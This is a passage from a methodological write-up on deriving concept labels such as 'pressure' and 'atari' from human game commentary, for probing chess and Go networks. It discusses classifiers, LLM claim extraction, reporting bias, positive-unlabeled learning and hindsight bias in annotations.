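A label also needs to record which player the concept applies to. Sometimes the commentator names the color, but players who annotate their own games tend to write "I", "my" and "he". One GameKnot player writes that "my forces are anchored around the pawns on e3 and h5", which identifies a side only if the writer's color is known. Go reviewers often write "you" for the player who submitted the game. A yes-or-no label for "pressure" omits the side, so it groups positions where White is applying pressure with positions where White is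 under it.

### Training a classifier on comments

A researcher can label some comments by hand and train a program to label the rest, instead of choosing keywords. Jhamtani and colleagues did this to sort chess comments into their six categories. For each category, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between positive and negative examples. The input was the set of words in the comment, with no information about their order or the board.

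An SVM in its usual linear form computes a weighted sum of a comment's word counts, adds a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. A linear probe computes the same kind of total from activations. An SVM is more flexible than a keyword search because it can learn that "trying" and "so that" tend to signal a plan, even though neither is a chess term.

Jhamtani and colleagues set aside some of their 1,000 hand-labeled comments to measure accuracy. The table below compares their results with those of a program that always answers no, assuming each category is as common in the set-aside comments as in the whole collection.

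| Category | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Direct description | 71% | 68.6% |
| Planning or rationale | 65% | 68.8% |
| General comment | 78% | 70.1% |
| Contextual information | 87% | 87.4% |
| Move quality | 90% | 92.0% |
| Comparison | 77.7% | 96.3% |

If the assumption is right, four of the six do worse than a program that ignores the comment. For example, only 8% of sentences are about move quality, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 92% of the time, which is better than the 90% for move quality.

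The assumption may well be wrong. Jhamtani and colleagues might have tested on a more even mix of positive and negative examples, in which case 65% for planning would be a modest improvement on 50%. The category shares also come from the classifiers' own output, and they don't match the number of examples used in later experiments. Going by the shares, there should be about half as many comparisons as comments on move quality, but those experiments used 5,397 comparisons and 793 comments on move quality. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the classifier can recognize a plan.

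The categories are also inconsistent. In the hand-labeled examples, Jhamtani and colleagues list "maybe Ke1 was better" under rationale and "i think it would have been better to play nxe5" under comparison. Both comments say a different move would have been better. A classifier trained on such examples can get both right only by relying on accidental differences in wording.

For comparisons, Jhamtani and colleagues replaced the SVM with hand-written rules, such as checking for the word "better", because the rules outperformed it. This rule labels the comment about Ke1 as a comparison, but the hand label does not. Both the rule and the hand label count the comment about a bishop's "better diagnol" as a comparison, although it compares diagonals rather than moves.

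Classifiers seem to do better on narrower questions. Kamlish (2019), in *SentiMATE*, trained one classifier to find chess comments about the quality of a move and another to decide whether the comment was positive or negative. Both were over 90% accurate. A classifier like the second could help with a comment like "Bad shape", where the keyword search misses the criticism. But it detects whether the writer likes the move, and a writer can dislike a move that creates a lot of pressure.

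To label pressure itself, a researcher would have to read perhaps a thousand comments and mark those in which the writer claims the position has it. The classifier, trained on these marks, could detect pressure described in other words, such as "bearing down on", which a keyword search for "pressure" misses. But because it ignores word order, it would still handle conditional statements poorly and could not tell which side has the pressure.

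### Splitting comments into claims

Hebbar and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.4, to split each comment into atomic claims. The input is the text of the comment, and the output is a list of short statements about the board, along with a verdict on whether the writer considers the move good or bad. Most of the work is in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The prompt deals with many of the problems above:

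- Each claim contains a single fact, so "the queen moves to the center and attacks the bishop" becomes two claims.
- Each claim repeats all the moves that lead to its position. "White can capture the bishop" becomes "After Nxd7 Nh5, White can capture the bishop on g6".
- Moves that the player could have made instead go in a separate list, with their own claims.
- A conditional claim must include its condition. If the condition is missing, the model drops the claim.
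- The model leaves out history, general chess advice and claims about what a player was thinking.

The rule about alternatives works well for "maybe Ke1 was better". The model would list Ke1 as an alternative and mark it as better than the move played, which is more informative than labeling the comment "rationale" or "comparison". The rule about players' thoughts is less helpful for labeling plans, because it discards the main advantage of self-annotated games. The model drops statements such as "Black intended" a particular move, but keeps plans that the writer spells out as a sequence of moves.

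Hebbar and colleagues also had to decide how to interpret negative wording. Their prompt counts "far from ideal" as a bad verdict but "not the best" as a good one, because a move can be decent without being the best. The rule is consistent, but not every writer will follow it. One of the comments Jhamtani and colleagues use to illustrate move quality is "This is not the best move", which the player could easily have meant as criticism.

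Splitting a comment into claims doesn't check whether they are true. In the prompt's example, a Black bishop on f5 skewers a queen on b1 and a knight on c3, meaning it attacks both along one line. This is impossible because the diagonal from f5 to b1 passes through c2, not c3. The mistake doesn't matter here, since the model is supposed to extract the claim anyway and leave the checking for later. But a researcher who used these claims directly as labels would record a skewer that cannot exist.

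According to Hebbar and colleagues, the language model can also produce wrong claims or leave out necessary context, especially when a claim depends on an earlier sentence or on moves that the writer didn't spell out. The only way to find out whether the model misread a comment is to read the comment again, whereas anyone can see why a keyword search gave a comment its label.

### The c-file comment under each method

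The differences are easier to see when all the methods are applied to the same text: "If White ignores the threat, Black gets pressure on the c-file."

The list that Tomlin and colleagues used produces 30 zeros because the comment has no Go terms. Six of their control words appear: "if", "white", "the", "threat", "black" and "on". With a similar list of chess terms, the program would record both a threat and pressure. The threat label is right, but the pressure label is a false mention, because the comment refers to pressure that doesn't yet exist in the position.

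The classifier from Jhamtani and colleagues would probably file the comment under planning. That category describes the kind of comment but doesn't indicate pressure, so a researcher would have to train a new classifier for pressure. Suppose the new classifier learned a weight of 2 for "pressure", −1.5 for "if", and 0 for everything else, with a constant of −1. These numbers are invented, but a classifier could easily learn similar ones.

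"Black has pressure on the c-file" scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is yes. The earlier c-file comment scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the answer is no, which is correct. But "Black has pressure on the c-file even if White trades rooks" also scores −0.5, although the pressure is real. The classifier has learned to lower the score for "if" regardless of what the condition applies to.

A classifier that ignores word order can't identify which side has the pressure. It gives "If Black ignores the threat, White gets pressure on the c-file" and "If White ignores the threat, Black gets pressure on the c-file" the same label, because they contain the same words.

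Under the instructions from Hebbar and colleagues, the language model could drop the claim about pressure for two reasons. The claim resembles "creates pressure", which the prompt excludes, and its condition refers to a threat that the comment doesn't describe. If an earlier sentence stated that Black was threatening to take a knight, the model might keep a claim about the threat.

| Method | Threat in the position? | Pressure in the position? | Which side? |
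|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | Yes | Not yet | Black |
| Keyword search with chess terms | Yes | Yes | Not recorded |
| Classifier with the invented weights | No label | No | Not recorded |
| Atomic claims from the existing prompt | Only if earlier text explains it | No label | Black, if the model keeps the claim |

Leaving a comment unlabeled is better than labeling it wrongly, provided the researcher treats the label as missing. If the program fills every gap with a zero, a comment the model dropped counts as evidence that there is no pressure. That happens to be right for the c-file comment, but it would be wrong for "Black's last move creates pressure on the c-file", which the same rule excludes.

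A different prompt could do better by asking for the concept, the side that has it, the position it applies to, and whether the commentator asserts, denies, predicts or imagines it. The c-file comment would then give a threat by Black in the current position and conditional pressure for Black in a later one. The researcher could use the threat as a label and leave out the pressure. Matsuyoshi and colleagues tagged similar information by hand, but not the side or the position.

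The prompt would still need to explain what counts as pressure. A commenter might write that Black's rooks are "bearing down on" a pawn, and the language model would label this as pressure or not depending on how it interprets the term. It may well apply the term more consistently than thousands of forum members do. But the labels would then partly reflect its interpretation, and nobody has shown that chess players share it.

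## Concepts that are present but not mentioned

Even a program that interprets every comment correctly can extract only what the commentator wrote. If a commentator sees pressure on the c-file but writes only about a knight, the pressure can't be labeled from the text. Many moves have no comment, and most comments name only one or two of the ideas present.

The professional shogi commentators skipped 62% of positions. Reviewers on the Go Teaching Ladder wrote about 48 comments per game, and a full-size Go game often lasts more than 200 moves, so they probably skipped a larger share. The share for GameKnot is unknown because Jhamtani and colleagues seem to have recorded only the moves with comments.

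Tomlin and colleagues use only boards that have a comment. This avoids mislabeling boards without one, but it skews the sample toward positions that a reviewer found worth writing about, which probably contain more mistakes and more fighting than average. An omission within a comment harms the labels more directly, because if the reviewer doesn't mention an atari on the board, the position becomes a negative example of atari.

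### Why commentators leave things out

Most Go comments are too short to cover everything on the board, and reviewers often leave out atari and eyes that both players can already see, as Tomlin and colleagues note. Reviewers may also skip ideas that the pupil is too weak to use.

Jhamtani and colleagues describe a chess move that a commentator could report as a pawn moving or as a pawn blocking a check. Both are true, but the check matters more to the player. For other moves, no single fact stands out, and different commentators choose different ones. Commentators may also vary their choice to avoid monotony, in which case leaving a concept out has little to do with the position.

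Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but phrases for plane crashes appear more than twice as often in the text. The text isn't all American or all about 2006, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Gordon and Van Durme had real-world figures for only a few topics, so they show that the bias exists but don't estimate its usual size.

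People may leave obvious things unsaid partly because they follow a principle described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They may still mention expected things if they care enough about them. If the same is true in Go, a reviewer might point out an obvious atari against twenty stones and ignore one against a single stone. Whether a concept is mentioned would then depend on how much it matters as well as how obvious it is.

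Writers can still mention expected facts in passing. Gordon and Van Durme's example is "Both my legs hurt", which assumes that people have two legs. Similarly, a Go reviewer might write "White ignores the atari" about an atari that everyone can see. A keyword search would find this mention, but the obvious atari it found would mostly be ones that a player handled strangely, and these may not be typical.

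### Positives and unknowns

When a comment doesn't mention atari, there may be none on the board, or the reviewer may not have bothered to mention it. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied the same problem in a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. A protein missing from the database may belong there but not have been added yet, so they treat the listed proteins as positive examples and the rest as unlabeled, with no confirmed negatives.

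For game commentary, their model is

P(mentioned | position) = c(position) × P(concept | position).

The left side is the chance that the comment names the concept. On the right, P(concept | position) is the chance that the position contains the concept, and c(position) is the chance that the commentator mentions it when it is present. The equation holds only if commentators never mention a concept that is absent, since it has no term for false mentions.

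Elkan and Noto assume that c, the chance that a concept is mentioned when it is present, is the same for every position that contains it. Suppose c is 0.14, and two positions have a 90% and a 50% chance of containing atari. Their chances of a mention are then 12.6% and 7%. Multiplying probabilities by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a classifier that learns to predict mentions can also rank positions by how likely they are to contain the concept, even without confirmed negatives in its training data. Dividing its output by c gives the probability that the concept is present.

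Elkan and Noto showed this with 500 positive and 1,000 negative synthetic points. They labeled only 20% of the positives and trained a classifier to separate these from all the other points. After they corrected its output with an estimate of c, the classifier closely matched one trained on all the true labels wherever both classes had many points. So commentary can fail to mention a concept in most of the positions where it is present and still be useful, provided the omissions are random.

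Omissions in commentary are unlikely to be random. For example, reviewers may mention obvious atari much less often than subtle atari.

| Type of position | Positions | Chance of a mention | Expected mentions | Expected omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious atari | 160 | 5% | 8 | 152 |
| Subtle atari | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| No atari | 800 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers mention atari 28 times, and 20 of those mentions (71%) come from the fifth of cases that are subtle. If they had mentioned subtle and obvious cases alike at the overall rate of 14%, only about six of the 28 mentions would have been of subtle cases. A classifier trained on the actual mentions therefore learns to detect something closer to atari worth mentioning than to atari in general.

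A classifier that distinguished the three types perfectly would still rank obvious atari above no atari, because a 5% chance of a mention is more than zero. But a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of activations, so it often can't separate the types with certainty. Suppose it identifies an obvious atari in one position and assigns another a 20% chance of a subtle one. The chance of a mention is 1 × 0.05 = 5% for the first and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for the second, so the probe ranks the second higher, even though only the first is certain to contain an atari.

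False mentions make this worse. If reviewers also wrote "atari" in 6% of the comments on positions without one, perhaps while discussing moves that nobody played, then even a perfect predictor of mentions would rank positions with an obvious atari below positions with none. False mentions would also outnumber true ones, 48 to 28.

Variation in c, the probability that a positive example is labeled, doesn't change the ranking if c rises with the probability of the concept. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe a case in which the clearest positives are the most likely to have labels, as when doctors diagnose a disease more often in patients with more symptoms. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) discusses a similar assumption, that ranking examples by their probability of being positive gives the same order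 as ranking them by their probability of having a label. Commentary on atari probably violates both assumptions, because reviewers skip the clearest cases.

The chance that a reviewer mentions a strategic concept, such as pressure, may rise and then fall as the concept becomes more obvious. A weak reviewer won't mention pressure that is too subtle for them to notice, and a strong reviewer may not mention pressure that any player would notice. Reviewers would then mention the cases in between, and which cases those are would depend on the reviewer and the pupil.

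### Learning presence and mention separately

Image captions are a better test of omission than web text because people have separately labeled the objects in many of the same images. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared these labels with captions for 73 kinds of object, using a collection with five captions per photograph. The most often omitted kind was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. A single Go comment may well omit more, since five captions give people five chances to mention something.

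Many of the omitted objects were small or medium in size, so people seem to skip what is minor. They also skip what is typical. In an example from Misra and colleagues, the caption for a yellow motor scooter mentions its color, but the caption for a bunch of yellow bananas does not. An atari left unmentioned because it is obvious is like the color of the bananas, and one left unmentioned because it threatens only a worthless stone is more like a small object in the background. Both are still positive examples of atari.

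Misra and colleagues trained a network to make two predictions for each word: whether the thing is in the image, and whether a person would mention it, given whether it is there. Let f be the chance of a mention when the thing is absent. In the notation used above, the network combines its predictions as

P(mentioned | image) = c(image) × P(concept | image) + f(image) × (1 − P(concept | image)).

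With f at zero, this is the same equation as for the Go comments. The network can therefore account for false mentions as well as omissions, and both rates can vary from image to image. Misra and colleagues trained it only on the captions, without the object labels. The captions alone don't ensure that the first prediction represents presence, so they began training as if people mentioned everything present and nothing else, then let the rates change during training.

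They tested the predictions against the object labels using mean average precision. This measure is higher when a classifier ranks images with an object above those without it, and it is averaged over all the objects. An ordinary classifier trained on the captions scored 63.7, and the network's prediction of presence scored 66.8. A classifier trained on the object labels scored 76.3, so modeling the omissions closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on object labels.

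Another experiment suggests that letting the rates vary by image helps. On 1,000 common caption words, tested against the captions this time, the ordinary classifier scored 34.0. The network scored 34.3 when its rates were the same for every image and 36.3 when they could vary. An ordinary classifier with as many extra parameters did not improve, so the gain didn't come only from making the network larger.

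A Go researcher could train the same kind of model on comments, but the improvement would probably be modest. The result also depends on how the model divides each mention rate between presence and relevance. If few comments mention pressure, the comments alone can't show whether pressure is rare or commentators rarely mention it when it is present.

### Estimating the rate of mention

The most direct way to find c is to label some positions exhaustively and count the mentions. A program can find every case of atari. Tomlin and colleagues have rule labels and comment labels for eyes, walls and cuts on the same boards, so anyone with their data could estimate how often reviewers mention each one. The rule labels are approximate, though, and a late position may contain many eyes that reviewers have no reason to discuss.

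To estimate how often commentators leave pressure unmentioned, strong players would have to judge whether it is present in each of a sample of positions, including those where the commentator didn't mention it. They would need an agreed definition of pressure. Checking only the positions with mentions would show how many mentions are false but not how many are missing.

Once the rates are known, a researcher can give more weight to the kinds of mention that are rare. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, weight each positive example by 1/c, using its own value of c. In the atari example, a mention of an obvious atari counts as 20 positions and a mention of a subtle one counts as two. This gives 8 × 20 = 160 obvious positions and 20 × 2 = 40 subtle ones, which are the true numbers. A single rate of 14% would give the same total of 200,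 but about 143 of those positions would be subtle.

Each mention of an obvious concept stands for 20 positions, but the other 19 are still labeled as negatives in the data. To cancel them out, Bekker and colleagues add a copy of the mentioned position, labeled negative and given a weight of −19. On average, this gives the same training error as the complete set of true labels would.

However, small errors in a low rate produce large errors in the weights. If a researcher estimates the 5% rate from the 160 obvious atari in the example, chance alone would typically give between 3 and 13 mentions. The correct weight is 20, but the estimated weight would be 53 with 3 mentions and 12 with 13. *PUe* (2026), which uses similar weights, warns that the bias can become large when an incorrect rate is close to zero, and that underestimates are especially harmful.

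Estimating c without exhaustive labels is riskier. Elkan and Noto average the predicted chance of a mention over the examples that have one. This average equals c if c is constant and every mentioned example is certain to be positive. In the atari example, the average is too high because 20 of the 28 mentions are of subtle cases, which commentators are more likely to mention. Even with perfect predictions, it is (8 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5) / 28 = 0.37, while the true overall rate is 0.14. Dividing 28 by 0.37 gives an estimate of only about 75 positions that contain atari, when 200 do.

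Bekker and colleagues also developed a method that learns the rates and the classifier together. They tested it on eight datasets after hiding some of the positive labels, with rates between 0.2 and 0.8. It achieved significantly better ROC AUC than two methods that assumed a constant rate and one that treated every unlabeled example as negative. Treating all unlabeled examples as negative sometimes beat assuming a constant rate, so a correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than no correction.

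But they had added four artificial attributes to control which labels went missing, and they told the method which attributes these were. They explain that the labeling rate has to depend on fewer attributes than the concept does, because otherwise a low labeling rate looks the same as a low chance that the example is positive. A Go researcher could use the reviewer's identity or the pupil's rating, which affect what gets mentioned. Obviousness is harder to handle because it depends on the same stones that make the atari. Mentions can also depend on things that aren't on the board, such as whether the reviewer explained the same atari two moves earlier. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) says that modeling is impossible when the labels depend on variables missing from the data, so a researcher would at least want to include the earlier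 comments.

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs more information about the positives but makes fewer assumptions about the missing labels. Each positive example comes with a confidence score, such as the share of several annotators who agree with the label. The method gives more weight to high-confidence examples that resemble few other labeled examples. The scores only have to rank the examples correctly, so they don't need to be accurate probabilities.

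For pressure, this might mean asking several players about each position where a commentator mentions it, which is much less work than examining every position. The method still needs every kind of positive example to have some chance of being labeled, because weighting can't recover a kind of pressure that commentators never mention.

### Treating silence as unknown

A researcher who can't estimate separate rates can still avoid treating every silent comment as a firm negative. If P is the chance that a position contains the concept before anyone reads the comment, then the chance after finding no mention is

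P(concept | not mentioned) = (1 − c)P / (1 − cP).

Suppose a position has a 50% chance of containing a concept before we look at the comment. If reviewers mention the concept in 14% of the positions where it is present, a comment that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to 46%. If they mention it in half of those positions, the chance falls to 33%. Elkan and Noto include each unlabeled example in training twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, and use this probability to set the weights. With a mention rate of 14%, the position would be a positive with a weight of 0.46 and a negative with a weight of 0.54. An ordinary keyword label would make it a negative with a weight of 1.

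This correction requires a value for c, the probability that a commentator mentions a concept that is present. Even a rough value may be better than the assumption behind ordinary keyword labels that commentators always mention every concept present. If c varies between positions, using one value for all of them doesn't fix the ranking. Omitted mentions also affect the probe's measured ROC AUC, so it is worth labeling the test positions exhaustively even if the training positions keep their comment labels.

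### When salience is the target

Selective mention is useful for learning what people find worth saying. A teaching program that pointed out all 200 atari would be tiresome, and the 28 that reviewers mentioned are a better guide to what a pupil needs to hear. Misra and colleagues found a similar benefit in image captioning. Their caption-writing program scored 92.8 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, when it used their network's predictions of what people would mention, and 89.7 with the ordinary classifier's predictions.

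Salience could also be worth looking for in a policy network. Strong players pay more attention to the ataris that matter, and a researcher may want to know whether a network also distinguishes these from the rest. Comment labels suit this question better than rule labels, which mark every atari the same way.

The same labels can mislead a researcher who uses them to claim that a network represents atari. Reviewers may mention atari most often when a player has just missed one, so a probe could score well by detecting blunders rather than atari. Salience is a confounder here because it affects the labels separately from the concept.

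A researcher can use rule labels to check whether a probe trained on comments has learned atari in general. If the probe scores positions with an obvious atari no higher than positions without one, it hasn't. If it can also predict which atari the reviewers mentioned, it must be using something other than the presence of atari, because every position in that comparison has one.

Pressure is harder to separate from salience. An atari on a worthless stone is still an atari, but players may not say that a rook puts pressure on a pawn unless the pawn matters. If so, part of what makes a position worth remarking on is also part of what players mean by pressure, and correcting for all the effects of salience would remove some of the concept too.

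## Comments written by someone who knows what happened next

Suppose Black moves a rook from a8 to c8 because a white bishop is attacking it, and an engine rates the position as level. Ten moves later the rook helps win a white pawn on c3, and White goes on to lose. An annotator who has seen the whole game writes beside the rook move, "White is already under pressure." If White had won from the same position, the annotator might well have written nothing about pressure. A keyword search for "pressure" would then give the same position opposite labels.

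This can happen in any collection whose commentators wrote after the game, which includes the Go Teaching Ladder and most of GameKnot. A label leaks information from later play if

P(label | position, later play) ≠ P(label | position),

where later play includes the result. The right side is the chance that a position gets the label when all we know is the position. The left side is the same chance once we also know how the game continued.

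A hypothetical annotator ignores the actual pressure in a position and writes "under pressure" about 40% of the positions from which White lost and 10% of the others. If White loses half of the games that reach a certain position, that position gets the label 25% of the time. The rate is 40% when White lost and 10% otherwise, so the label leaks information about the result that the position doesn't contain.

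### Hindsight bias

One cause is hindsight bias. The annotator knows that White lost and overestimates how clear this was when the rook moved.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of four possible outcomes as fact, a different one for each group, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

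Students who read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, compared with 57.2% among students who read that the British had won, which was the largest difference. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its average estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The effect on the odds was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If annotators behave the same way, their comments on upsets would make the worst labels.

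Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers became cautious only after heavy setbacks. Students rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and at 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. This effect probably matters more for comment labels than the change in probabilities, because annotators seldom write down probabilities but constantly choose which features of a position to mention. An annotator who knows that White lost a pawn on the c-file has a reason to mention the rook on c8.

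Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still gave it an average of 9.2 points more than students who didn't know it. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who had not read the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A Go teacher has a similar task when judging what a pupil should have seen during the game.

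Attempts to repeat the 1975 findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 repeat of the second experiment with 890 participants. The broader evidence is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review article, reports that later studies found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It also concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so a warning in the annotation guidelines is unlikely to fix the labels. Helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might work better.

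### Outcome bias

An annotator can also remember that the position was level and still call Black's rook move excellent because Black won. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by its result. It mainly affects praise, blame, and symbols such as "!" and "?", whereas hindsight bias affects descriptions of the position.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) separated the two effects by telling people the odds. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

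Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%, and gave the rest equal ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people. This time different people rated the successes and the failures, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still 0.64 among those who said outcomes shouldn't count.

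Even the result of a rejected option can affect how people judge a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 on average when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won.

Chess annotators often know more than the player did, because analysis after the game may show that a sacrifice the player rejected would have won. Chess involves no chance, so this is fair evidence about the move, but it is poor evidence about the player's thinking if the win took an hour to find with an engine. A "mistake" label can therefore be right about the position but unfair to the player, which may not matter to a researcher studying positions.

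### Signs of the problem in chess writing

There seems to be no well-known experiment that measures either bias in chess or Go annotators. The students' figures can't be assumed to apply to them, because a strong player is much better equipped to judge a position than a student is to judge a war in Nepal.

Chess writers recognize the problem. The chess historian Edward Winter calls "annotating by result" one of the most formidable traps in chess writing. Annotators often imply that the winner did everything right and the loser never had a chance. The chess blog post *Unclear process of annotation* (2009) shows how someone can fall into this trap with good intentions. Its author analyzes a game to find out why it ended as it did, which is a sensible aim for a student but makes the result the starting point for every comment.

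Some of the GameKnot comments plainly depend on later moves. Jhamtani and colleagues reproduce one that reads, "He tries his trick, which of course is noticed." The writer is describing the opponent's move but already knows that the reply will deal with it. If the trick had worked, the comment on the same move would presumably have been very different. In another comment, a player writes that a move defends the knight "but it doesn't matter, as the time is ripe". It is unclear whether the writer saw at the time that the defense would fail or knows it only because it did.

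Jhamtani and colleagues also asked people who had passed a short chess quiz to judge comments on 100 moves. The judges accepted only 70.4% of the human-written comments as correct for the move shown, even though all of these comments came from the category of plain move descriptions. The researchers found that comments often contained information about the game beyond the move. Some of that information may be about later play, but some must be about earlier moves, so the remaining 30% of comments is not an estimate of leakage.

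### Players who explain themselves

Players who annotate their own games have another reason to distort what happened: they want to look good. The winner in the example may claim to have moved the rook to c8 to attack the c-pawn, when the real reason was to get it away from a bishop. The loser may blame the position and write that the pressure was already unbearable, or blame one unlucky blunder and write that everything was fine until then. Self-justification can therefore add false mentions of pressure or remove true ones, depending on the excuse.

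Players can misreport their thinking without lying. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the USSR in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A player who writes notes a month after a game may similarly misremember a vague hope as a plan.

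An annotator with nothing to defend can make a similar error by reading a plan back into earlier moves. Black's rook reached c8, later attacked the c-pawn and then won it, so the moves look like steps toward a goal. This fits one of Fischhoff's suggested explanations for hindsight bias, that people may work backward from the outcome and so miss the other ways things could have gone, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit misses the wrong turnings. The comment "Black begins the attack on the c-pawn" would then label the position with a plan that nobody had yet formed.

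Players who annotate their own games already know which plan worked when they write. This weakens the main argument for using their comments to label plans, which is that only the player knows what the plan was.

### What the leak looks like to a probe

The networks in probing experiments don't receive later moves as input. Tomlin and colleagues studied two Go networks. One receives only the current position, encoded as the stones, their liberties, and information about ko, a rule against immediately repeating a position by recapturing. The other also receives part of the game's history.

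The part of the leaked information that nobody could have predicted is just noise to a probe. If White loses half of the games that reach a position, the imaginary annotator's label appears 25% of the time, and no probe can predict which 25%. The errors lower the probe's ROC AUC just as careless labeling would.

But the position often does help to predict the result. The chance of a label, given the position, is a weighted average over everything that might happen next:

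P(label | position) = Σ P(label | position, later play) × P(later play | position),

where the sum covers all possible continuations. Suppose White loses 90% of the games from one group of positions and 10% from another, and the groups are the same size. The same annotator labels 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% of the first group and 13% of the second. A probe that ranks positions by White's chance of losing then achieves a ROC AUC of 0.66, although the annotator paid no attention to pressure.

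Networks like AlphaZero learn to predict the result as well as to choose moves, so their activations probably contain the information such a probe needs. A researcher could easily mistake this information for a representation of pressure. A simple check is to predict the labels from the network's expected score alone and see how much the probe improves on that prediction.

A network may also compute likely future moves. Jenner and colleagues (2024) report evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero. If a network's activations at the rook move already encode the coming loss of the pawn on c3, a probe could use this to predict the annotator's comment. This might not be a mistake, since players could reasonably say that a pawn is under pressure when best play wins it. However, look-ahead would concern moves that the network rates highly, while the annotator knows the moves that were actually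 played. If White lost the pawn through a blunder that the network would not predict, the label is still noise.

### Testing for leakage

Researchers could measure the leak with the tests below, none of which seems to have been run on game commentary.

The simplest test uses existing collections. A researcher would find pairs of similar positions with equal engine scores and opposite results, then compare how often annotators mention pressure on the side that lost and on the side that won. If annotators mentioned pressure in 4% of comments on positions later lost and 3% of comments on positions later won, about 5,300 comments of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. More would be needed in practice because comments on the same game are not independent. The larger collections probably have enough text, though strict matching would discard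 most of it.

However, two positions with the same engine score can differ in difficulty, since a position that is level with perfect play may be very hard for a person to defend. People will lose it more often, and an annotator who doesn't know the result will be right to mention pressure. The comparison would count such comments as leakage. Matching positions on the players' ratings and on how many moves keep the balance would reduce this error. Comparing games that reached exactly the same position would be better still, but most repeated positions occur in the opening, where there may be little pressure to discuss.

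A second test compares live and post-game commentary on the same positions. The shogi commentary that Mori and colleagues collected appeared during the matches, so a researcher would also need notes written afterward on the same matches. Live commentators also have less time and a different audience, and either difference could change how often they mention a concept.

Fischhoff's design avoids these problems. Strong players would receive a game up to a certain move and comment on the position. A random third would learn nothing about the result, another third would read that White won, and the rest would read that Black won. Any systematic difference in how often the groups mention pressure would come from the reported result, because the position and the kind of annotator would be the same. The experiment would also show whether the reported result affects the use of "pressure" more than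 the use of a concrete term such as "pin". That seems likely, since an annotator can check a pin on the board.

Removing comments that contradict an engine would not solve the problem. The comment "White is already under pressure" is consistent with an engine score of zero, because White may still have a defense that holds.

### When later play is evidence

Not every label that depends on later play is wrong. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 30% chance that Black's rook move was part of a plan against the c-pawn. Black then puts the second rook behind the first, which the annotator would expect 80% of the time with such a plan and 20% of the time without one. The chance that there was a plan rises to

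0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

This reasoning is sound, and an annotator who ignored the later moves would judge the plan less accurately. Baron and Hershey make the same allowance in their account of outcome bias. An outcome can be fair evidence of what the decision maker knew, provided the person judging doesn't already have that information. A player's intention is private knowledge of this kind. The inequality at the start of this section detects any dependence on later play, so it can't distinguish a good inference about intention from a bias.

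The next few moves are usually much better evidence of a plan than the final result, which may depend on a blunder thirty moves later. A researcher could therefore show annotators a short continuation when they label plans and hide it when they label pressure.

Even an accurate label for a plan may be of little use for a probe if the network receives only the position, because the player's intention can't be determined from the position alone. The moves the network would play next are more relevant than the human player's moves for finding out whether the network has a plan of its own.

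## Training probes on comment labels

In the main experiment with comment labels, Tomlin and colleagues trained probes on two policy networks, using keywords from Go reviews as labels. The probes predicted better than chance which Go terms a reviewer had used, but much less well than they predicted labels computed from the board. Errors in the comment labels could account for much of the gap.

### The two networks and their scores

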